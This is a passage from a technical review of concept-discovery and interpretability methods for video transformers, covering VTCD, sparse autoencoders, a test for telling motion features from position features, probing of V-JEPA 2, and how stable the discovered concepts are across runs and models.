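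In the middle layers, concepts began to follow objects. TCOW's most important concept, in layer 5, covered both the object the model had to track and similar-looking objects nearby. Kowal and colleagues suggest that the model first identifies things it could confuse with the target. A concept in layer 9 followed the target itself throughout the video. TCOW was the only model without concepts for hands, which makes sense because its synthetic training scenes contain no people.

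Late layers had concepts that seemed to represent events or relations between objects. For "dropping something into something", VideoMAE's most important concept covered the object until it fell, then both the object and its container. The second most important covered only the container, as a ring around the object. In all four models except InternVideo, some concepts picked out a container before anything had fallen into it. InternVideo may have lacked such concepts because much of its training used still images. The version of VideoMAE trained without action labels had these concepts too, so a model can learn them just by filling in missing video.

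The project page, *VTCD* (Kowal, Dave and colleagues, 2024), shows a similar sequence for TCOW, with positions in layer 3, collisions in layer 7, a container with its contents in layer 10 and tracking through occlusion in layer 12. These are selected examples, and people labeled them by watching the highlighted regions, so a "collision" concept might respond to any two objects that are close together. *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test* (Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich, 2026) addresses the general problem of mistaking position for motion.

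The importance scores also complicate the idea of a steady build-up across layers. TCOW's last layer had the lowest average importance of all twelve, despite its impressive example of tracking through occlusion. In VideoMAE, layers 6 and 12 were the most important.

### Comparing concepts with the true masks

TCOW allows a more objective check because its correct output is known. Given a mask of one object in the first frame, it predicts three masks for every later frame: one for the target, even if it is hidden, one for the object in front of it and one for its container. Kowal and colleagues looked for the concepts inside TCOW that best matched the true masks. The scores give the overlap as a percentage of the combined area:

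| Source of the mask | Target | Occluder | Container |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best concept from random crops | 3.0 | 31.5 | 43.3 |
| Best VTCD concept | 19.2 | 69.7 | 73.8 |
| TCOW's own output | 36.8 | 76.8 | 78.2 |

They conclude that VTCD reaches "up to 94%" of the supervised model's performance. The figure is 94% for containers, 91% for occluders, and only 52% for the target, the object that TCOW has to follow.

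Part of the reason may be that targets are often small and hidden, while containers are larger and usually visible. A small object covers only a few patches, so a mask made of whole patches fits it badly. When another object completely hides the target, even TCOW's own output scores only 16.0.

The figures for TCOW's output are identical to those that Van Hoorick and colleagues report for just 27 scripted videos, in which an object falls into a container and a sliding box then pushes the container along. Copying the target's first mask into every frame scores 7.8 on these videos, so the VTCD concept does follow the target to some extent. On 200 more varied videos, TCOW scored 53.0 for targets, 70.5 for occluders and 71.6 for containers. If Kowal and colleagues measured their concepts on the varied videos instead, VTCD's score would be only 36 per cent of TCOW's for targets, but slightly higher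 than TCOW's for containers.

A more serious problem is that they used the true masks to pick the best concepts. With 144 heads and several concepts in each, some will fit a large object well by chance. The random-crop concepts went through the same selection and did much worse, so selection isn't the whole explanation. But tubelets, unlike crops, follow the edges of objects, which would give them an advantage even if the model didn't represent containers at all. An untrained copy of TCOW would be a better control. In the NAVE experiments, even an untrained transformer's clusters often matched objects when the cluster was chosen using the true box.

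A good overlap also doesn't show that a concept means "container", since a concept for large round objects would cover a pot equally well. To distinguish the two, researchers could check whether the concept covers empty pots, or the same pot before anything falls in.

The test on DAVIS'16, a standard collection of videos with outlined objects, used the labels more fairly. Kowal and colleagues used the training videos to find the heads whose concepts matched the objects best. On new videos, they ran VTCD on those heads only and chose the concept that best fitted the object's mask in the first frame, which the task provides. They then measured the overlap in the whole video, first with the raw concept masks and then after refining them with SAM (Segment Anything Model), a model that outlines objects from a box or a few points:

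| Model | VTCD | VTCD and SAM |
|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE, no action labels | 45.0 | 68.1 |
| VideoMAE, action labels | 43.1 | 66.6 |
| InternVideo | 45.8 | 68.0 |

None of these models had learned to segment videos, so the results are good evidence that some heads track objects. There is no score for copying the first mask, but Van Hoorick and colleagues found that it scored only 15.8 on a related set of DAVIS and YouTube videos with many occlusions. The higher figures depend heavily on SAM, which finds the outlines itself, so they mainly show that the concept was in the right place.

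### Replacing the tubelets

A tubelet that covers a swinging baseball player includes the swing, the shirt and perhaps some of the field, so it's unclear which of these the concept represents. *Disentangled Concepts Speak Louder Than Words* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduces DANCE, a method that separates them. It clusters sequences of human poses to get motion concepts and uses a language model to list objects and scenes. A new layer on top of a video model then predicts these concepts, and a simple classifier chooses the action from those predictions alone. In a user study, more than 70 per cent of responses favoured DANCE over VTCD for understanding why a model had made a prediction.

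Poses can't describe the motion of an object such as a rolling ball, so *TraCE* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) clusters the paths that points on people and objects follow through a video. On a score for how well the top concepts covered the objects that people were handling, TraCE reached 63.5 per cent and DANCE 7.6 per cent. Removing the concepts that matched the true direction of movement lowered accuracy from 81.1 to 56.9 per cent, while removing the same number of concepts for the opposite direction left it at 82.2 per cent.

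These motion concepts are clearer than tubelets, but the poses and paths come from separate tools, and the researchers train the new layer to recognise them. TraCE's removal test shows that its own classifier relies on the concepts, but not whether the original video model groups its activations this way, which is what VTCD is designed to find out.

Sparse autoencoders work directly on the model's activations and need neither tubelets nor a compactness setting. Tjitrahardja (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations*, trained one with 16,384 units on V-JEPA 2 activations from 3,000 first-person video clips. The clips provided 24.6 million training tokens, while VTCD has at most 360 tubelets per head. In half of the clips, an object changed state, for example in shape or texture, and annotators had marked when the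 change began.

A linear classifier detected these changes somewhat better from the SAE's codes than from the original activations, with a balanced accuracy of 68.2 per cent, compared with 65.4 per cent. However, the classifier had 16 times as many inputs when it used the codes, and the result comes from a single split of the data.

The features were not obviously easier to interpret than tubelets. Tjitrahardja examined five clips for each of the ten units whose activity rose most around the marked moment. Five units had a recognisable pattern, and the clearest fired when a hand moved an object or shifted its grip on it. The other five were ambiguous. Across all the units, the time of peak activation correlated only weakly with the time of the change (at most 0.15).

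## Telling motion from appearance in video features

An object in a video can't move without changing where it appears in the frame, so a feature that seems to represent motion may only represent position. Suppose a cup slides across a table from right to left. One feature responds to objects on the right, another to objects in the middle and another to objects on the left. They fire in turn, and a classifier that receives all three can detect that the cup moved left, although none of them represents movement. People can also misinterpret a single feature. If it responds more strongly the further left an object is, its activation rises throughout the clip, and someone watching would probably label the feature "moving left".

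Li and colleagues call this the coupling problem. They call a feature static if it can be computed from a single frame, and temporal if it requires several. The problem also affects VTCD, where people named the concepts by watching highlighted regions.

### Features that flicker

Most SAEs encode each token separately, so nothing links a patch's code in one frame to its code in the next. Dokme and Vishwanath (2026) measured the effect on video features in *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs with 6,144 units on 10,000 clips from Something-Something-v2, using the TopK rule to keep 64 units active per token. The average correlation between consecutive frames fell from 0.435 in DINOv2's original activations to 0.277 in the SAE's codes.

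They attribute the drop to TopK's hard cut-off. Suppose a unit needs a value of at least 0.50 to stay active in a certain patch. A "hand" unit at 0.51 stays active, but if it falls to 0.49 in the next frame, TopK sets it to zero. The hand has hardly changed, yet the feature disappears and may return a frame later.

Part of the drop may be harmless, though. When a hand leaves a patch, the "hand" unit there should switch off, and a unit that correctly fires in only one or two frames will have a low correlation.

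To make the codes steadier, Dokme and Vishwanath added a contrastive loss, which rewards the SAE for giving a patch a similar code in consecutive frames and a different code from other patches. With their default settings, the loss for one patch is

loss = −log [ exp(10*s*₊) / sum over *j* of exp(10*s*ⱼ) ]

Here *s*₊ is the cosine similarity between the patch's code and the code at the same place in the next frame. The sum covers this matching patch and all the others in the batch. If there is only one other patch, with a similarity of 0.2, the loss is 0.002 when *s*₊ is 0.8 and 0.31 when flickering lowers *s*₊ to 0.3. Without the other patches, the SAE could minimise the loss by giving every patch the same code.

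They also combined this loss with a Matryoshka design, in which the first fifth of the dictionary has to reconstruct each token by itself. These are the results for DINOv2, where accuracy is that of a linear classifier that recognises 174 actions:

| SAE | Frame-to-frame correlation | Variance explained | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original activations) | 0.435 | – | 17.4% |
| Standard TopK | 0.277 | 45.4% | 19.1% |
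| Contrastive | 0.299 | 32.0% | 20.2% |
| Contrastive and Matryoshka, balanced | 0.360 | 33.4% | 20.4% |
| Contrastive and Matryoshka, tuned for correlation | 0.462 | 28.1% | 20.0% |

The contrastive loss alone recovers about a seventh of the lost correlation. Combining it with a Matryoshka SAE raises the correlation above that of the original activations, but the combined version explains much less of the variance than the standard SAE. It also replaces TopK with BatchTopK, which lets the number of active units vary between patches and may reduce flicker by itself. The comparison doesn't include a Matryoshka SAE without the contrastive loss, so the separate effect of each change is unclear.

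Dokme and Vishwanath also averaged the standard SAE's codes over time. They say that this improves the correlation "by construction", but their figures don't support this. One setting gave 0.280, practically the same as no averaging, and another gave 0.210. Averaging should make consecutive frames more alike, so Dokme and Vishwanath may have measured the averaged versions differently from the others.

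A feature can be steady across frames without encoding anything about time. DINOv2 processes each frame separately, so none of its features can represent motion, yet the combined SAE raised their correlation to 0.462. The contrastive loss favours features that stay the same from frame to frame, such as those for a tabletop or the colour of a sleeve. It would discourage a feature for the moment when something starts to move, because that feature would change abruptly. Contrastive training makes concepts easier to follow through a clip, but it doesn't separate motion from appearance.

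### Which features the action classifier uses

Dokme and Vishwanath then set some of the SAE's features to zero without retraining the action classifier. With the contrastive SAE, removing the ten features with the largest classifier weights lowered accuracy by 9.3 percentage points, from 20.2 to 10.9 per cent. Removing ten random features did not lower accuracy. With the standard SAE, removing the top ten lowered accuracy by only 1.0 point, which suggests that the contrastive loss concentrates information about actions in fewer features.

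The 9.3-point drop probably overstates the effect, because for each type of SAE they used the version most sensitive to such removals. The drop also shrank when they removed more features, with accuracy at 10.9 per cent without the top ten and 16.1 per cent without the top 100. They attribute a similar recovery in the standard SAE to interactions between positive and negative weights, so removing ten features may have unbalanced the classifier as well as deprived it of information. Since this classifier is separate from DINOv2, the experiment doesn't show what DINOv2 itself uses.

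### A lead that depends on the measure

VideoMAE's and DINOv2's features both had an average Monosemanticity Score of about 0.68 when Dokme and Vishwanath used CLIP to judge how similar two video clips were. The score measures how alike the clips that activate a feature are. Their earlier scores, based on each model's own activations, were 0.97 for VideoMAE and about 0.36 for DINOv2, which had made VideoMAE's features seem far more interpretable.

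A likely explanation is that VideoMAE gives almost all clips similar vectors. Any group of clips then looks uniform, whatever the feature responds to. Such scores are therefore comparable between models only if similarity is measured with the same outside model.

Dokme and Vishwanath conclude that the two models' features are equally monosemantic, but a difference might not show up in the CLIP scores. All twelve combinations of model and SAE type scored between 0.668 and 0.683. Since Klotz and colleagues found that an untrained SAE can score about as well as a trained one, random groups of these clips might also score close to 0.68.

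### A test that position detectors can't pass

Li and colleagues designed the No-False-Positives test to identify features that can't be static. They use videos in which a white ball moves across a plain grey background, so the ball's position fully determines each frame. At each time step, they record a feature's activation in the patch that contains the ball's centre. They then compute how this activation covaries with a measure of motion, such as speed, across the video.

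In ordinary videos, a static feature can easily covary with motion. The test prevents this by spreading the ball's starting positions evenly over an area larger than the screen, so some balls roll in from outside, some roll out, and some never appear. The activation counts as zero whenever the ball is off-screen.

In this example, a ball is on a screen with three cells in a row. It is at rest in the first time step and has moved one cell to the right in the second, so its velocity is 0 and then 1. With two time steps, the covariance between velocity and activation is a quarter of the change in activation. The position feature in the table has an activation of 4 when the ball is in the left cell, 8 in the middle cell and 12 in the right cell. The motion feature has an activation of 4 whenever a visible ball has just moved.

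| Start | Position feature | Covariance | Motion feature | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just off the left edge | 0, then 4 | +1 | 0, then 4 | +1 |
| Left cell | 4, then 8 | +1 | 0, then 4 | +1 |
| Middle cell | 8, then 12 | +1 | 0, then 4 | +1 |
| Right cell | 12, then 0 | −3 | 0, then 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0 | | +0.75 |

If the researchers used only the two starts that keep the ball in view, both features would average +1 and look equally like motion detectors. Adding the start where the ball leaves the screen and the one where it enters brings the position feature's average to exactly zero. Starts from which the ball never appears add only zeros.

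The same argument works for any static feature. Let *f*(*t*) be the activation at step *t*, *m*(*t*) the measure of motion, *M* its average over the video and *n* the number of steps. The covariance is

(1/*n*) × sum over *t* of *f*(*t*) × (*m*(*t*) − *M*)

Now average this over all starting positions while keeping the motion the same. At every step, the ball is equally likely to be in each visible place. The average activation of a static feature is therefore the same number, *μ*, at every step, and the expression becomes

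(*μ*/*n*) × sum over *t* of (*m*(*t*) − *M*) = 0

because differences from an average always add up to zero. The proof requires the starting position to be independent of the motion. If the measured average is clearly different from zero, the feature can't be static.

The test has to use covariance instead of correlation. Correlation divides by the size of the changes, so in the example every start would count as +1 or −1, and the position feature's one large drop would count no more than a small rise. The feature would then average +0.5, and the test would wrongly flag it as temporal.

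### Temporal features in four models

Li and colleagues made 3,000 such videos. They tested each coordinate of the final layer, and each feature of SAEs trained on Something-Something-v2, against five measures of motion: speed, horizontal velocity, vertical velocity, size of acceleration, and direction as an angle. They chose SAEs with an L1 penalty because TopK features flicker. A strict significance threshold kept the expected number of chance findings below one per model.

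| Model | Axes flagged | SAE features flagged | SAE features testable |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE, with action labels | 92.1% | 109 of 6,144 (1.77%) | 637 |
| VideoMAE, no action labels | 70.3% | 172 of 6,144 (2.80%) | 571 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 28.7% | 62 of 8,192 (0.76%) | 2,783 |
| TimeSformer | 55.5% | 13 of 6,144 (0.21%) | 93 |
| DINOv2 | 0% | 0 of 6,144 | 597 |

The result for DINOv2 is reassuring because DINOv2 has features for the ball's position but can't compare frames. Every video model has at least some features that depend on more than the ball's current position.

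In a check with artificial activations, the test flagged every direction in which at least about 0.004 per cent of the squared length was temporal. It will therefore usually flag an axis that mixes a trace of motion with many static properties, so the high shares of flagged axes don't mean that most of a layer represents motion.

The low shares of SAE features are misleading for a different reason. Most features never fired on the ball videos, which look nothing like clips of hands and household objects. Of the features the test could assess, it flagged 30 per cent in VideoMAE trained without action labels, 17 per cent in VideoMAE trained with them, 14 per cent in TimeSformer and 2 per cent in V-JEPA 2.

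V-JEPA 2's numbers are low partly because of the choice of layer. The test flagged 51 per cent of the model's axes in an early layer, 84 per cent in a middle layer and 29 per cent in the last, so the middle is probably the best place to start looking for motion features.

### What a flagged feature may represent

Under Li and colleagues' definition, a feature that tracks the frame number also counts as not static, because it depends on something other than the ball's position. In the three-cell example, a feature with an activation of 4 in the first step and 8 in the second, wherever the visible ball was, would average +0.75, the same as the motion feature.

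Such a clock could be mistaken for a motion feature in the real test if, for example, the balls tended to accelerate more at the start of the clips than at the end. Video transformers receive information about time with their tokens, but DINOv2 doesn't, so the DINOv2 control can't rule this out. This may be partly why three of the four video models had far more axes flagged for acceleration than for any other measure, a result Li and colleagues could not explain. Using motions whose average speed, velocity and acceleration stay constant throughout the clip would remove the problem.

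If each token covers two frames, a feature that simply measures the amount of white in a patch could covary with speed. When a fast ball leaves the patch between the two frames, the token contains less white than it would with a slow ball. Few people would call this feature a concept of motion, even though it uses both frames. Such a feature can't explain the results for TimeSformer, whose tokens cover one frame each.

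The test also can't identify which kind of motion a feature represents. Suppose a model stores velocity along the direction (1, 0) and acceleration along (0, 1). A ball with a velocity of 2 and an acceleration of 3 then gives the activation (2, 3). But one could also describe the same model as storing velocity along (1, 1), and "acceleration minus velocity" along (0, 1):

2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (0, 1) = (2, 3)

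Both descriptions fit every possible activation, so "the velocity direction" has a meaning only relative to a chosen list of concepts. Li and colleagues selected motions for which their five measures were almost uncorrelated with each other, but they also prove that no set of videos can separate velocity from every other property of motion. With their eight time steps, at least one other property always covaries with velocity at 86 per cent or more of the strength of velocity's own signal.

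A feature that the test doesn't flag may still be temporal. It might respond only to hands, to changing brightness, or to a kind of motion that doesn't rise and fall with any of the five measures. Direction is especially hard to test this way because angles wrap around. Leftward movement is both 180 and −180 degrees, so a feature for "left" is active at both ends of the scale and may not covary with the angle. The lack of direction flags in V-JEPA 2's last layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer doesn't represent direction.

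### Erasing the flagged features

If action recognition depends on temporal features, erasing them should lower accuracy more than erasing other features. Li and colleagues removed the directions of the flagged SAE features from every token and measured accuracy on 1,740 clips from Something-Something-v2. For comparison, they also removed two other sets of the same size: features that had shown no sign of covarying with motion, and features chosen at random from those the test hadn't flagged.

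| Model | Nothing erased | Flagged | Apparently static | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE, with action labels | 62.9% | 57.2% | 60.2% | 60.2% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 68.1% | 57.8% | 54.0% | 56.2% |
| TimeSformer | 49.5% | 46.0% | 45.5% | 49.0% |

Erasing flagged features did the most damage only in VideoMAE, where the difference of 3.0 points amounts to about 52 clips. In V-JEPA 2, it did the least damage of the three. In TimeSformer, it did slightly less damage than erasing apparently static features.

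One possible reason is that the ball videos miss the motion features that matter for clips of people handling objects. Another is that models can recognise actions by combining only static features, like the three cup detectors, across frames. Li and colleagues point out that DINOv2 models perform respectably on Something-Something-v2 this way. A model may therefore have real motion features but still rely mostly on a sequence of appearances.

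### Speed and direction inside V-JEPA 2

A more common way to look for motion is to train a linear classifier or regression, called a probe, to predict it from a model's activations. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) trained probes on every layer of three sizes of V-JEPA 2 and of VideoMAE v2, a later version of VideoMAE. In one set of 392 videos, a ball rolled in one of eight directions at one of seven speeds.

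Probes could read speed from the earliest layers, but they could read direction reliably only from about a third of the way through the network. At the same depth, they began to distinguish physically possible videos from impossible ones, such as those in which an object vanishes. These signals were clearest in the middle layers and weakened towards the output, which agrees with Li and colleagues' counts for V-JEPA 2.

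Li and colleagues object that a probe could be detecting a pattern of positions instead of motion, and the design of the ball videos makes this plausible. All the balls started within 2 metres of the centre in each dimension, and the fastest travelled more than 4 metres. A ball at the far right had almost certainly rolled to the right, so its position indicated its direction. The No-False-Positives test spreads its starting positions over a much larger area to avoid this.

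Joseph and colleagues also trained probes on patches from one half of the frame and tested them on the other half. In V-JEPA 2 Large, this began to work well at about layer 8 of 24, which is also where a single patch became enough for a probe. By that layer, the information is evidently no longer tied to one part of the frame. But it could still be information about position, since attention could have spread the fact that the ball is now on the right to every patch just as easily as the fact that it is moving right.

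The attention experiment is better evidence of motion processing. Blocking attention between tokens close to each other in space and time, in the layers where direction first becomes readable, reduced the fit of the direction probe from 0.97 to 0.14 (where 1 is perfect). Accuracy at classifying ImageNet pictures hardly changed, falling from 33.7 to 33.1 per cent. So reading direction, unlike recognising objects, depends on comparisons between neighbouring patches and moments. However, the experiment didn't test finding the ball, so the blocking may also have damaged information about position.

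Even if V-JEPA 2 represents direction of motion as such, no single feature seems to stand for "moving left". Joseph and colleagues trained a probe to read motion direction from the activations, removed the component it used, and then trained another probe on what remained. They had to repeat this for 40 to 50 rounds before motion direction was no longer readable. Individual neurons responded most to one direction of movement and gradually less to others, and their preferred directions covered the full circle.

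Changing the activations along one probe's direction left the decoded angle more than 80 degrees from the target, where a random angle would be 90 degrees off on average. Changing them along all the probes' directions brought the error below half a degree. The method partly guarantees the second result, because it uses probes rather than the model's predictions to judge whether the edit worked. The single direction's failure is more informative, because it suggests that an SAE would spread "moving left" over many units, and removing one of them would change little. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) extends this work by editing VideoMAE's activations with the kind of concept vectors that TCAV introduced.

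The ball videos are also much simpler than natural ones. On CLEVRER, a set of videos with several moving objects, the velocity probes became more accurate at about the same depth, but their fit never exceeded about 0.35 for any object type.

### Motion concepts from poses

DANCE's motion concepts, such as lowering or lifting the arms, are clusters of human pose sequences, so it doesn't need to search for motion inside the model. Lee and colleagues take the poses from short clips around frames where the picture changes a lot. They use GPT-4o to list objects and scenes, and a model trained on video and text to estimate which of them each clip contains.

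Separating the concepts in this way had little effect on accuracy. DANCE was slightly more accurate than the same video model without concepts on two datasets and slightly less accurate on two others, where it lost at most 2.8 percentage points. In a user study, participants rated how well each concept matched the movements in the clips that activated it. Pose clusters averaged 4.3 out of 5, concepts written by experts 3.4, and concepts written by GPT-4o 2.3.

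The poses contain no clothing or background, but DANCE doesn't use them when it classifies a new video. Instead, a linear layer predicts the motion concepts from the video model's activations, and it could learn to predict a "swing" from a baseball field in the background. Motion and appearance can therefore still be coupled in the predictions, even though the concepts are defined only by motion.

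Lee and colleagues provide some evidence against this. When they reversed a video of a person bowing, DANCE changed its prediction to "burpee", based on movements that resemble standing up. This is only one example, but they also tested DANCE on videos with altered backgrounds. For volleyball spikes, a suitable motion concept still activated, but the final classifier gave it a weight of zero. Raising the weight to 1 corrected 98 mistakes and introduced one, so in this case the motion concept was useful without the usual scenery.

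### Motion concepts from language

Other methods start with words. *Concepts in Motion* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) introduces MoTIF, which uses a vision-language model to list the objects and actions in training clips. A model such as CLIP then scores how well each phrase fits each short section of a video. MoTIF tracks each phrase's score over time separately, so users can trace the final classifier's answer to particular concepts at particular moments.

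These concepts come with names and are easy to edit. In one clip, MoTIF mistook real scooping for pretend scooping, and setting the score for "pouring" to zero in the first section corrected the answer. But a concept named after an action doesn't necessarily capture motion. Some versions of MoTIF score a single representative frame from each section, so their score for "pouring" can depend only on how pouring looks in a still image.

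Knab and colleagues tested whether MoTIF uses the order of events by shuffling the sections of each video. On artificial sequences in which only the order distinguished five classes, accuracy fell from 87.0 to 21.1 per cent, about the level of guessing. On real videos, shuffling made much less difference:

| Videos | Original order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Breakfast (preparing food) | 87.3% | 85.2–86.6% |
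| UCF101 (sports and everyday actions) | 94.7% | 94.5–94.6% |
| Something-Something-v2 | 30.0% | 26.9–27.4% |

MoTIF can use order when a task requires it, but these datasets rarely do. Shuffling whole sections also leaves any motion within a section intact, so the small drops this causes don't prove that the models behind MoTIF fail to use motion.

Phrases seem to lose a lot of information when the type of movement defines the action. On Something-Something-v2, MoTIF reached at most 41.9 per cent with an off-the-shelf model scoring the phrases, and 44.8 per cent with a scoring model trained further on that dataset. VideoMAE V2, which isn't limited to evidence expressed in words, reached 76.8 per cent. The gap was only 1.2 points on UCF101, where scenes and objects often identify the action.

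*Drop the Details, Get the Gist* (Yoshiyama, Wang and Nakashima, 2026) reports a similarly small gap for longer household videos. Its phrase-based model recognised recipes with 89.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 90.7 per cent for a model without concepts. Short phrases for objects and actions worked about as well as full descriptions of each step. Ingredients and tools may be enough to identify many recipes, so this result doesn't show that phrases can represent movement.

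A method like MoTIF can only track what its phrases describe, while an SAE or VTCD can find patterns that nobody has put into words. This is a considerable advantage for studying motion, but only if the patterns are temporal. A simple check for any of these methods is to repeat one frame for the length of the clip. If the "pouring" concept stays just as active, it is responding to appearance rather than motion.

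## Whether the same concepts recur across runs and models

Rerunning the whole discovery method to see whether a concept comes back is a more general check than repeating a frame, which tests only one concept from one run. If the concept disappears when only the random seed has changed, it may come from the method rather than the model. Recurrence doesn't prove that the concept comes from the model, because a biased method can produce the same artefact every time.

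Researchers make three kinds of comparison. Rerunning a method on the same model tests whether the method gives consistent results. Comparing checkpoints from a single training run shows when the model acquired a concept. Comparing different models shows whether a concept depends on how a model was built and trained, but the results are hard to interpret without reruns. If two runs on DINOv2 agree on only half their concepts, a similar disagreement between DINOv2 and CLIP may be due entirely to variation between runs of the method.

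### Rerunning the method on the same model

Two runs list their atoms in different orders, so researchers first have to pair them up. Fel and colleagues, who introduced the archetypal SAE, measure stability as the highest average cosine similarity that any one-to-one pairing can reach. With *k* atoms of length one in each dictionary,

stability = max over pairings *π* of (1/*k*) × sum over *i* of *d*ᵢ · *d*′π₍ᵢ₎

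A standard procedure called the Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing. Suppose each run produces two atoms:

| | Run B: (0.96, 0.28) | Run B: (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Run A: (1, 0) | 0.96 | 0 |
| Run A: (0.8, 0.6) | 0.94 | 0.60 |

The best one-to-one pairing follows the diagonal and gives a score of (0.96 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.78. Matching each atom from run A to its nearest neighbour instead would pair both with the first atom of run B and give a score of 0.95, even though neither closely resembles run B's other atom.

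Fel and colleagues trained each type of dictionary four times on DINOv2, with 2,000 concepts. The stable rank in the last column measures how widely the atoms spread out:

| Method | Stability | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, L1 penalty | 0.710 | 86.8 |
| SAE, TopK | 0.542 | 141.6 |
| SAE, JumpReLU | 0.539 | 128.0 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.925 | 5.4 |
| Convex NMF | 0.933 | 6.7 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.927 | 5.9 |

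An average score of 0.54 does not show what share of concepts survive a rerun. A score near 0.5 has been interpreted, as a first approximation, to mean that half the concepts survive and the other half are new, but the average would be the same if every concept had a counterpart with a similarity of 0.54. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses a more informative measure, the share of features with a counterpart whose similarity is above 0.7. Still, 0.54 is far above chance, since 2,000 random directions in 768 dimensions would score only about 0.1.

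The archetypal SAE, which keeps its atoms close to weighted averages of real activations, appears to learn consistent concepts across runs, but Brzozowski and Chung (2026) dispute this in *Ablating Archetypes*. Every archetypal run starts with the same k-means centroids as its atoms, while ordinary SAEs start with different random atoms. A high consistency score after training may therefore mean only that training didn't move the atoms far.

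Brzozowski and Chung trained archetypal SAEs from different random starts and tracked the distance between runs, measured as one minus the cosine similarity of nearest atoms. On the language model Pythia-160m, the distance fell to about 0.35 after 50 million tokens, compared with about 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs. In that setting, the archetypal constraint made independent runs converge more slowly.

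They also identify a problem with the cosine measure that affects DINOv2. If activations lie far from zero, all the centroids point in roughly the same direction. Pairs of DINOv2 centroids have an average cosine similarity of 0.298, which drops to about zero once the average activation is subtracted. Fel and colleagues say they standardised the activations, which would remove this offset, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code.

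The stable ranks suggest that the offset matters. For atoms of length one, one divided by the stable rank is the average squared cosine between the atoms and the direction they share most, which is 0.17 for the relaxed archetypal SAE and 0.007 for TopK. The three most stable dictionaries also have the most similar atoms, so even a poor pairing of atoms would score fairly well. This similarity can't by itself account for a stability of 0.93, but it exaggerates the gap between the methods.

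### What a low score can hide

Two dictionaries can differ in every atom and still span the same part of the activation space. If one run learns (1, 0) and (0, 1) while another learns (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), the stability is only 0.71, yet both pairs span the same plane. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) conclude that many unstable features likewise span subspaces that recur across runs. They estimated each feature's chance of reappearing in an independently trained SAE. Features that reappeared carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while unstable ones had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare surface forms (a description that fits text better than images).

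Two SAEs can have identical atoms, and therefore a perfect score, but still produce different codes. Suppose both have learned atoms for "fur", "grass" and "dog on lawn", and each can use up to two atoms per patch. For the earlier patch at the edge of a dog on a lawn, one SAE can use 0.5 of "fur" and 0.5 of "grass", while the other uses 0.71 of "dog on lawn". Both reconstructions are exact, but the "grass" unit fires only in the first SAE. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove that some dictionaries always allow such alternatives, and propose comparing the codes as well as the atoms. The codes are arguably more important than the atoms for anyone who uses heat maps to see where a concept occurs.

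### Concepts that move during training

In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) trained a small vision transformer on ImageNet for 300 epochs (passes through the data). To follow its features through training, they trained an SAE with 960 units on the CLS tokens of each of the twelve layers at many checkpoints.

They tracked a feature by comparing how it ranks the same images at different checkpoints and layers. They did this in two ways, applying the original SAE unchanged to the new activations and taking the best-matching feature from an SAE trained on those activations. They kept the higher of the two rank correlations, since the first method can miss a feature whose direction has rotated and the second depends on the new SAE learning the feature again.

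Features often moved between layers, mostly early in training and mostly towards the input. The average shift was about 2.5 layers where this migration was strongest. No more than about 4 per cent of a layer's features moved deeper by more than one layer at any checkpoint. A typical migrating feature was first detectable in later layers and then became detectable in earlier ones. The deep layers stabilised first, and the shallow layers never became as stable.

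The share of active features that responded mainly to a single ImageNet class also rose, from 70 of 825 (8 per cent) after one epoch to 461 of 1,406 (33 per cent) by the end of training. One would expect this from a model trained on class labels, but a model trained without labels might develop differently.

The tracking criterion is generous, so some long "lifetimes" may consist of weak resemblances. A feature counts as present wherever its similarity exceeds half of its second-highest value, so a feature whose best match elsewhere is 0.2 counts as present at any similarity above 0.1. Järve and colleagues also list repeating the experiments with several seeds as future work. Until someone does, it's hard to tell how much of the change between two checkpoints comes from the transformer and how much from training a new SAE.

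### Rosetta neurons

The search for units shared by different vision models largely goes back to *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), by Dravid and colleagues. They generated 1,600 images with a GAN, a type of image generator, and ran the images through other vision models. Each unit produces a map of where it is active in each image, and units in different models can be compared by how well their maps correlate.

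A unit in the generator and a unit in another model match if each is among the other's five nearest neighbours. A Rosetta neuron is a generator unit with a match in every other model. The researchers merged generator units with nearly the same maps, such as several that respond to edges, into one concept.

Some pairs of units will be mutual neighbours by chance, because the criterion is relative. Two networks with 1,000 unrelated units each have a million possible pairs, and each pair has a (5/1,000)² chance of being mutual neighbours, so about 25 matches are expected. Requiring a unit to have partners in three other networks at once lowers the expected number to about 0.02. Agreement across several models is therefore much stronger evidence than agreement between two.

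*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) applies the idea to transformers. It matches neurons in DiT, an image generator, with neurons in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, at five sizes up to about 4 billion parameters.

### Rosetta concepts in video models

Kowal and colleagues extended the idea from neurons to the concepts that VTCD finds. They compared the same four video models as before, using clips of two actions: rolling an object across a flat surface and dropping one object behind another.

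The score for a group of four concepts, one from each model, is the area that all four masks share divided by the area that at least one of them covers. Kowal and colleagues found forty groups that passed their filters, with an average score of 17.1 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent across all possible groups. They take the difference as a sign that the matches are significant.

However, the filters make most of this difference inevitable. They kept only the most important 15 per cent of each model's concepts, then discarded every group that scored 15 per cent or less, so an average of 17.1 means that most of the surviving groups only just passed. The forty high scores could also owe a good deal to chance, because there were so many candidate groups. If each model had 700 concepts, the importance filter would leave 105 per model, enough to form more than 120 million groups of four.

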